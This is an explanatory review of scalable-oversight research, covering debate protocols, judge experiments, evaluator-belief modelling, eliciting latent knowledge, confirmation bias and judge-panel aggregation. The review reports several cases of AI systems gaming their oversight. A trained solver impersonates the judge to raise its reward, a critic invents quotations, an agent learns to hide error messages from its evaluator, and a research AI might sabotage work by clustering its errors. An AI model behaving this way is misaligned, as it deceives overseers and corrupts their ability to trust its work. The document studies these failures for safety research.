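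The protocol lets Bob change the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of questions. If the judge is wrong on no more than that fraction, an honest Bob can correct every error, which protects against false claims. But a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice loses some debates in which she is right. The protocol is a worst-case-safe choice that rejects some true claims in order to guard against false ones.

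Suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can overturn two answers. If Alice needs three particular answers in her favor, Bob can defeat her by overturning one of them. If she needs any three out of five, she still wins after he overturns two. With ε at 3%, he could overturn a third and defeat that argument as well.

### Everyday questions and the questions debaters choose

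The assumption depends on the choice of μ. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The two can be very different. Suppose people answer 1% of natural questions incorrectly, and the debaters learn to ask those questions 50 times as often, relative to the others, as people normally would. The judge would then be wrong about a third of the time. A low error rate on natural questions therefore doesn't guarantee a safe debate.

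If Bob's allowance is also a fraction of natural questions, an honest Bob can still correct all of these errors. But if the debate stays within a strange region that makes up less than ε of natural questions, a dishonest Bob can overturn every answer there, whatever Alice argues. Measuring the allowance on the induced distribution avoids this problem, and the designer can infer that distribution from the debaters' behaviour. However, the judge's error rate on that distribution may be high and can change whenever the debaters learn something new.

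There is also a practical problem with Bob's marking rule. It has to give a yes or no for every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a copy of Bob instead:

- Bob sees the statement under debate, and the designer saves a snapshot of him, called Cliff.
- To find out whether Bob has marked a question, the designer asks Cliff. Cliff returns to his saved state after each answer, so he can't adjust later answers to fit earlier ones.
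- The designer draws questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many.
- Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff marks.

The check takes little work because it needs no correct answers. If Cliff marks none of 300 sampled questions, for example, the designer can be about 95% confident that he marks fewer than 1% overall. But Cliff must work out in advance how he would treat any question that might come up, which could be very hard. Irving considers building him gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same questions. With realistic limits on computing power, the protocol can also handle only sets of errors that have a short description.

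### The exchange about ε

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose ε. An experiment can't measure the judge's error rate on many of the questions people would most want to ask, because those questions have no known right answers to compare the judge's answers with.

Wei Dai also offered an analogy which suggests that few arguments would survive. It replaces the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ gives every program the same weight. If the programs are 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them, and an ε of 0.1% lets Bob overturn about 10²⁷ of the oracle's answers. No debate could consult that many, so Bob can overturn every relevant answer. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

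The analogy assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the statement under debate, as he does in the snapshot version. Making him choose beforehand might help, because a dishonest Bob could no longer tailor his rule to one argument, while an honest Bob could still mark every question the judge gets wrong. But the honest Bob would have to know all of the judge's errors in advance, which is even harder than what Cliff already has to do.

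Irving replied only to the question about choosing ε, and gave two options. Developers could compare ordinary answers with more accurate ones, for instance from teams of experts with more time, which would give them some information about ε if they also know μ. Or they could choose ε to keep the system competitive, by raising it until the system stops making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it a little. He admits that the second option "isn't amazing".

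Neither option fully answers the objection. Comparison with experts reveals mistakes that extra care removes, but not misconceptions that the experts share. Setting ε by competitiveness means no longer trying to estimate the error rate. If the system stops being useful at an ε of 2% and people are wrong about 5% of questions, the developers will settle just below 2%, where the guarantee does not apply, and they will not be able to discover this from the procedure.

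Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed model of human error. Tiredness, for example, produces fairly random mistakes, while manipulation produces predictable ones. Such a model could give up fewer true claims than a single limit on all errors, but would protect only against the kinds of error somebody had thought to include.

### What prover-estimator debate assumes

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge because of the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which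 one, so he will probably dispute a true claim and lose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Bob give a probability for each of Alice's subclaims instead of finding the mistake. Alice picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and Bob's probabilities for its parts have to be consistent with the probability he gave it. The last round compares his probability with the human's answer. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and otherwise loses.

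In the example, Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice calls this too low and a judge could settle the claim directly, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average gain of zero. More generally, Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's expected gain small by using moderately more computation than she does, provided each step has few subclaims.

The drawback is that honest arguments must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most δ changes the conclusion with probability at most ρδ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has a ρ of 4, because changing a random quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because changing one at random always breaks the proof, though each step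 has only a 10% chance of being changed.

With d rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With three rounds, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the proof, so the proof gives a much weaker training signal. If the only arguments Alice can find are less stable than the protocol allows for, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

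All of this caution concerns the debaters rather than the judge. In the theorem, the human's answer counts as the truth, so if people share a misconception, Alice is rewarded for the conclusion that follows from it. Like Irving's condition, stability favours arguments with more evidence than they need. It protects against small errors in Bob's probabilities, but not against a final question that people consistently get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem. Their guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so even a perfect judge won't identify the right debater every time.

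### What the safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

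Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to cancel out during training, so they need to limit only the systematic ones. Because an AI model would imitate human judges for most of the training, they must show both that people's systematic errors about the world are limited and that the model's systematic errors in imitating people are limited. Trial debates in mathematics could test the first claim, but the results might not carry over to questions without checkable answers. Nobody knows how low the error would have to be, or whether people have undiscovered biases. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased.

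For the remaining errors, the analysis switches to the worst case and assumes that each one does as much harm as it could. The system must therefore work only in settings where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster, such as an offline data centre that the company resets after every project.

The calculation for this last step again depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose a project involves 1,000 actions, 0.1% of all actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one project. If the errors are independent, sabotage happens in about one project in nine million. If they cluster, the same average error rate could produce sabotage in one project in ten. A system trying to sabotage research would have a reason to cluster its errors.

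### Experiments with human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) reports experiments on whether rhetoric can cause people who judge debates to make systematic mistakes. A language model wrote 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a device that exploits a known bias: repetition of early information, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. That side was right in half of these debates.

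In a study by Liu and colleagues, 369 people each judged one debate. Rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, though none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one of six language models and moved none the other way, so the figure overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But a debater trained to win would select its arguments much more thoroughly than the researchers selected these debates.

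Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the order was fixed within each story and one pair of stories may have been harder than the other. In either case, judges were wrong more often than right about two of the stories, and a majority vote among more judges would make this worse. If each of 21 judges had an independent 41% chance of being right, their majority would be right 20% of the time.

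These results support the assumption that judges make systematic errors. They also suggest that a list of questions people get wrong is too simple a model of those errors, since the same evidence led to different verdicts depending on how a debater presented it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer, it went from 51.3% to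 48.8%.

The rise, from 38 to 53 people out of 92, was statistically significant, but the final figure is not reliably better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, so people who guessed both times would have produced part of the improvement. Another group, who read debates before discussing them, went from 52.0% to 63.0%. That final figure is better evidence that debate leaves people more accurate than chance, although the rise was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

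Carro and colleagues also combined people's answers into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individuals in the same two conditions were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added little. Discussion after the debate added nothing. The results suggest that debate can correct some mistakes, but they don't show whether the remaining ones are random or shared. They are also weak evidence about the worst case, because the debaters were assigned their statements, whereas a trained debater could look for the false claims that people are most likely to accept.

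### Experiments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same task to several AI models that were weaker than the debaters. The results varied more than the paper's title suggests. Without any planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. The change for Claude was not quite significant. GPT-5.2 and Claude had less to gain because they started far above the accuracy that people reached after a debate.

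Researchers tested the effect of shared mistakes on panels of AI judges by planting a false belief in some members of each panel and a true one in the others. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When all seven members were copies of one model, discussion lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Members in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority members gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. This fits the calculation for shared errors, in which repeating a judgment helps only if the judges differ. Because the researchers planted the beliefs, the experiment doesn't show how often AI judges share a mistake naturally.

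*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with checkable answers. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another could agree or disagree with it. The gain below is in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

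| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

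Debate helped in the first three rows, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In those rows, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, the judge checked what the critic said, and judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. But each of the five pairings had either both or neither, so the data can't show whether one would be enough.

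The critic's first message produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing. The results contradict the assumption that the judge makes no errors. They are also evidence against treating a judge's mistakes as independent of the debaters, because a judge who repeats the critic's opinion also repeats the critic's errors.

The judge's errors matter more in training, because the debaters can learn what it gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model, kept unchanged, as the judge. Ordinary training rewarded a solver for convincing the judge. Debate training added a critic, which received more reward when the judge believed the solver less. The reward was the average of eight separate verdicts by the judge, so it already included the standard remedy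 for random errors.

Even with averaging, the solver learned to exploit the judge during ordinary training. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is strong evidence that the judge makes systematic errors that a debater can find without being told about them.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% in training on the correct answers, and it didn't collapse afterwards. Slower learning may partly explain why the verdicts stayed accurate longer, since debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. This makes it harder to tell how much the critic's arguments contributed.

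The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words mostly stopped this, though they also left less room to explain subtle mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again. A word limit deals with a weakness that the designers have noticed. They could notice this one because mathematics problems have known answers, but the questions that most need debate have no known answers to check the judge against.

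## Modelling evaluators who cannot see everything

Most evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log or a finished piece of code, and unlike a judge in a debate, they don't hear from someone with a reason to point out hidden problems. They rate what they believe happened, but the usual reward model treats their ratings as ratings of what actually happened, so training can reward an AI system for seeming to succeed. A designer can try to correct for this by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. A model that specifies those beliefs exactly risks being wrong, but one that allows for many possible beliefs may fit the ratings without revealing what the evaluator wants.

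### The hidden error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that runs on it. The evaluator sees only the log. Once the driver is installed, the agent can stop, or it can try to install CUDA, either normally or with an added command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

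Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, stopping is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −6. The installation works half the time. Let h be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log is silent. The evaluator then values a silent log at −6h.

| | True average | Average rating if h = 50% | Average rating if h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
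| Stop | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Install, errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

When h is 50%, hiding errors earns a higher rating than showing them, because a silent log gets −3 and a visible failure gets −5. This remains true until h reaches 5/6, or about 83%. In a simulation with both probabilities at 50%, Lang and colleagues found that the agent learned to hide errors and that the evaluator overrated it by 1.5 points on average, as in the table.

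A more suspicious evaluator prevents this but can cause a different problem. If the installation works only 10% of the time, stopping is best, since an ordinary attempt is worth −3.9 on average. But an evaluator with h at 90% rates stopping at −5.4, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, as it also did in the simulation. Suspicion is a safe assumption about silent logs, but here it leaves the agent 3.9 points worse off on average than if it had stopped.

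Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of them must occur if the policy with the best ratings is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the best ratings. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.) It starts from the identity

average rating − true average = average overrating − average underrating.

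The policy that training favours has a higher rating and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its rating minus its true value is larger. The evaluator must therefore overrate it more than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underrate it less, which is overjustification.

This can happen even when the evaluator's beliefs are reasonable. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would give ratings that are right on average. But a belief about the agent's behaviour that is accurate before training can become wrong once training has taught the agent to hide errors.

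### Working back from beliefs to values

A designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can include them in the reward model. Lang and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary RLHF in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that included the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting did not determine the true values.

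In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings depend only on an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function that gives an enormous reward to successes with suppressed errors, and a correspondingly low one to ordinary successes, fits the ratings perfectly. It would teach the agent to suppress errors even though the model of the evaluator is exactly right.

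Lang and colleagues represented beliefs as probabilities over every possible sequence of events, which is unrealistic for a complicated task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or secure. Their human belief model has four parts:

- the features that matter to the evaluator
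- how strongly each feature is really present in anything the AI might do
- how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present, given what they see
- any known restrictions on how the evaluator might value the features.

The rating and the true value then differ only in which strengths they use:

rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value of the feature)

true value = sum over features of (true strength × value of the feature).

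The designer uses the ratings and the believed strengths to solve for the values, and then applies those values to the true strengths.

One of Lang and Forré's examples is an evaluator who overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. Suppose, for illustration, that two programs are both valid and both contain such a flaw. The evaluator misses the flaw in the first program and rates it 3, but notices the flaw in the second and rates it −2. A designer who knows that the evaluator missed the first flaw can infer that validity is worth 3 and a security flaw −5, so the first program is also worth −2. A reward model fitted directly to the ratings has two programs with the same features but different ratings. It minimises squared error by scoring both 0.5, which makes insecure code look better than no code.

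The correction depends on the second program, because if the evaluator had never noticed a security flaw, any value for flaws would fit the ratings equally well, including a large positive one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings leave no such ambiguity about true values. A model is complete whenever the features of everything the AI might do can be written as weighted sums of feature combinations that the evaluator has believed they were seeing. An evaluator can therefore miss many problems, as long as they sometimes notice each kind and the designer knows which ones they missed.

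That last condition is demanding, but it doesn't have to be met exactly. Lang and colleagues prove, for their version of the model, that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a bounded error in the inferred values. The bound can still be large if the ratings barely distinguish some outcomes.

### A model broad enough to include the true one

Nobody has a full list of the features that an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement of an exact model. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other can. A designer whose model covers the true one has avoided misspecification. If the designer's model is also complete, any feature values that fit the ratings under it lead to the true values, so the designer does not need to identify the true belief model.

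The drawback of a broader model is that it can leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, because anything the ratings leave open under the true model also stays open under a model that allows more.

A robot hand on a 2 × 2 grid illustrates this. One square contains a button, and the hand earns a point whenever it presses while on that square. The evaluator looks at the grid from below, so they can see which column the hand and the button are in, and whether the hand presses, but not which row either is in. The hand and the button can be arranged in 16 ways. The evaluator treats rotations and mirror images as the same, which leaves three kinds of arrangement: the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite.

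| The designer's model | Unknown values of pressing | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of arrangement (the true model) | 3 | None |
| 16 arrangements, with equal values for rotations and mirror images | 3 | None |
| 16 arrangements, with any values | 16 | Some |

Both of the broader models cover the true one, but the last is too broad. Under it, the designer could add 10 points for pressing in an arrangement where the hand is next to the button, and subtract 10 for pressing in its top-to-bottom mirror image. The evaluator can't tell these arrangements apart and considers them equally likely, so the two changes cancel in every rating. A robot that adopted these values would rather press next to the button than on it.

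A broad model therefore keeps the true reward function among the candidates, but the robot still needs a way to choose between them. The second model succeeds because the designer adds the reliable fact that orientation doesn't matter to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues suggest that future methods could act conservatively when several candidates remain. Simple maximin would not be enough, because the 10 points in the example could be any number, which leaves the worst case without a limit. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when rewards are unbounded. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which, even with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring those beliefs.

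To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a capable AI model as a very long list of features. Other researchers have found that simple weighted sums of these representations often correspond to human concepts. The designer also needs a second model that misses whatever the evaluator misses. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get one:

- giving the capable model only what the evaluator saw
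- prompting it to think like a typical evaluator
- using an earlier, less capable version of it.

The designer would fit the values to the ratings using the second model's representations, then apply those values to the first model's representations of what really happened.

The first option seems most promising when evaluators lack information rather than expertise, because it is easy to hide the same information from the model. It doesn't help when the evaluator sees everything but doesn't understand it. Prompting may not help much either, because a model can represent a fact internally even while its output contradicts it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it.

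### Rejecting a method after one counterexample

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, set a much stricter standard in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can check on the diamond only through a camera, so a thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but its training gives it no reason to tell anyone. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an addition to the system that answers questions about what the system knows.

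This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reports what is true according to the system's internal picture of the world. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera footage would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the footage correctly, but differ when a thief fools the camera.

The reporter that fits the data best can be the wrong one. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and mislabel ten because of what the camera shows. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990. If developers found and removed the ten bad labels, the two reporters would tie. Lang and Forré's proposal also simulates the evaluator, but only to interpret ratings, and it takes the final scores from a model of what really happened.

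Christiano, Cotra and Xu have one person propose a training method and another look for a counterexample, meaning a plausible situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. One counterexample is enough to reject the proposal, even if it is unlikely. For example, developers could favour simpler reporters, hoping that simulating a person is more complicated than translating the system's internal concepts. This fails if those concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated. Hiring better-informed people to label the videos also fails, because the reporter could simulate those people.

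This is worst-case reasoning applied to research proposals. It is quick and doesn't require experiments on AI systems that don't exist yet. It also exposes methods that work only because evaluators can still follow what AI systems do.

However, the standard may reject methods that would work in practice. It treats a method that fails in 1% of plausible situations the same as one that fails in 90%, but a developer who has to choose a method needs to know the difference. It would reject reward-model ensembles because every member can share the same error, although ensembles reduced overoptimisation in experiments. It would also reject all three of Lang and Forré's ways of imitating an evaluator, since an earlier version of a model could easily notice something that a person missed. If every known method has a counterexample, the standard doesn't help developers choose which to use in the meantime.

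The objection is strongest when the counterexample depends on an unlucky coincidence, and weaker when training pushes towards the failure, as it does when wrong labels reward the human simulator. Searching for counterexamples is therefore a good way to find out what a method relies on, but deciding whether to use the method also requires some estimate of how likely the failure is.

### Evaluators who know the AI's answer

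People who check an AI system's work usually know its conclusion, and often know that the system is usually right. Both can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments under these conditions, telling participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. They found no overall advantage for either method they tested.

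In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned a language model as much as they liked, and then answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

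| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation | 71% |
| People who had not read the two arguments | 69% |
| People who had read the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model helped people, but they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. The difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant. The two arguments did not significantly increase the improvement, although people who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

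The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers. Checking is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Always accepting the model's answer gives the highest accuracy but catches no errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when errors are harmful.

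The 72 successes are also less encouraging than they seem. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, despite its earlier mistake. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from different responses, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people. Newer models are also likely to contradict themselves less often than GPT-3.5, the model used in these conversations.

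The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. The participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

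People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list were slightly less accurate (72% compared with 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and paid a bonus for correct answers. At 20 minutes a question, the participants did up to about 1,700 hours of research in total, but they were no more accurate than the answers they were checking.

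After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias would produce this effect, but the randomised comparison can't show how much of it was due to this bias, because both groups saw GPT-4's answer before they started. Misleading web pages or a lack of expertise could also have contributed.

In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn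 more of what people know.

### Flaws that survive review

These weaknesses are a particular concern if AI systems write alignment research for people to review. The errors left in such research are likely to be mostly ones that reviewers miss. Suppose 20% of an AI system's studies contain a serious flaw, and reviewers can spot half of these flaws. If developers train the system on the reviewers' verdicts until every flaw they can spot is gone, 10% of its studies will still be flawed, but the reviewers will find nothing wrong. Training could even increase the number of hidden flaws if those flaws make results look more impressive. Something similar happened in mathematics with Kenton and colleagues' solver, whose reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

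The errors are also likely to be correlated, because copies of one system can make the same mistaken assumption in every study. Agreement among the studies is then only weak evidence that they are right, as it is among judges who share a misconception.

A research manager who estimates the error rate from the flaws that reviewers find will therefore be too optimistic. As a precaution, the manager can plant known flaws in some studies and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures how well reviewers find the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant, so it gives only limited information about other kinds.

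### How a panel of AI judges should combine its scores

Developers often replace human evaluators with a panel of AI judges and average their scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median. If two judges give 3 and 4, and a third is recorded as 0 only because its output was unreadable, the average is 2.3 and the median is 3.

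As with reward-model ensembles, the average is the better choice when errors are unbiased, but it is vulnerable to biased failures. If judge i fails with probability αᵢ, and its failed scores average μᵢ instead of the true score y, then the panel's average has a bias of

(1/N) × sum over the N judges of αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

Adding judges that fail in the same way doesn't reduce this bias. But the geometric median stays within a limited distance of the truth as long as fewer than half of the judges fail, no matter how extreme the failing judges' scores are.

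Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 AI judges on three benchmarks and grouped the judges into panels of three. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the individual scores with artificial failures.

| Failures added | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The geometric median's error was 0.01% to 6.4% higher, with a median increase of 0.9% |
| Unbiased noise | The average was slightly better |
| All zeros, or reversed scores | The two methods' errors stayed within 0.3 points of each other |
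| Each attribute randomly set to its lowest or highest score | The geometric median's error was 19% lower for one panel, at a 30% failure rate |
| Scores far outside the scale | The geometric median's error was up to about 540 times lower |

The median is therefore only slightly less accurate than the average on clean data. For one score and three judges with independent, normally distributed errors, the median's typical error would in theory be 16% higher than the average's. The measured difference is smaller, probably partly because the judges share many of their errors, which neither method can remove, and partly because most of the scores covered several attributes at once.

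The geometric median's largest benefit over the average came on a benchmark scored from 0 to 4, where the average's error was about 4,951 points and the geometric median's was about 9.2. Both errors are too large to be useful on that scale, and checking that each score lies between 0 and 4 would have caught most of the failures. The result with random extreme scores is better evidence for the geometric median, because every failed score there lies within the permitted range.

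Natural failures were much rarer than the artificial ones. On average, the scoring software couldn't read 0.6% of outputs on one benchmark, 3.4% on another and none on the third. However, one small judge produced unreadable outputs 33% of the time on some prompts. Acharya and colleagues removed these failures from the clean comparison and tested no failure rate between 0% and 10%, so they did not measure which method is better at the usual natural rates.

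A rough calculation suggests that the geometric median could still be worth using. Suppose the true score is 3, a failed judge gives 0, and a panel without failures has a typical error of 1 point. Each failure lowers the average of three judges by 1 point. If each judge fails 3.4% of the time, the average's typical error rises by about 5%, well above the 0.9% that the geometric median adds. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the increase is about 0.9%, so the two methods perform about equally well. But a developer can recognise an unreadable output and discard it or ask again, which is better than either method. The geometric median is therefore worth using only if enough failures look like ordinary scores, and nobody has measured how common those are here.

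Both methods are less effective when judges fail on the same prompts. With three judges, two failures are enough to corrupt the geometric median. If each judge fails 3.4% of the time, this happens in about 0.3% of cases when the failures are independent, but in 3.4% when all three judges fail on the same prompts. Acharya and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between judges in which examples they scored close to the reference. By their formula, a panel of three is then equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and adding more judges can't raise that above about two.

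If most of the judges share a bias, the geometric median can do worse than the average. Suppose an answer deserves a 2, but two of the three judges favour long answers and give it a 4. The average is 3.3, but the median is 4 because it discounts the one accurate score as an outlier.

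## Which threats to assume when building safeguards

Choosing how to combine judges' scores means deciding which failures to expect. Developers who build safeguards against misuse, or against an AI system that might itself be harmful, must similarly decide whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the worst one they can imagine. They might prepare for the worst for several reasons, which call for different defences.

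### Five reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) argues that researchers often confuse these reasons. The table lists his five main reasons and the defence each seems to require.

| Reason to assume the worst | Defence |
|---|---|
| Someone or something is searching for weaknesses | Close every weakness it could find |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Estimate how common the bad ones are and make them rarer |
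| Researchers want a solution that works everywhere | Solve a deliberately hard version of the problem |
| Effort makes more difference if the problem is hard | Choose projects that would help in that case |
| Many unlikely failures add up | Fix as many as possible |

Suppose a company knows of 20 ways to get dangerous instructions out of its chatbot, and blocks 19 of them. If users only found these ways by accident, and found each equally often, this would prevent 95% of incidents. But an attacker who tries all 20 will still succeed. Shlegeris makes the same point about a harmful AI system whose plans people review. Only a tiny share of possible plans may be both disastrous and hard to recognise, but the system will look for one of those.

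Unlikely failures that nobody is looking for need a different response. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI system's training data. He doesn't think this is likely, but guesses that there are about 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 39%. Preventing any single scenario would lower this by only 0.3 percentage points, while preventing half of them would lower it to 22%. It therefore makes sense to put a little effort into preventing many of them, even if each fix is imperfect.

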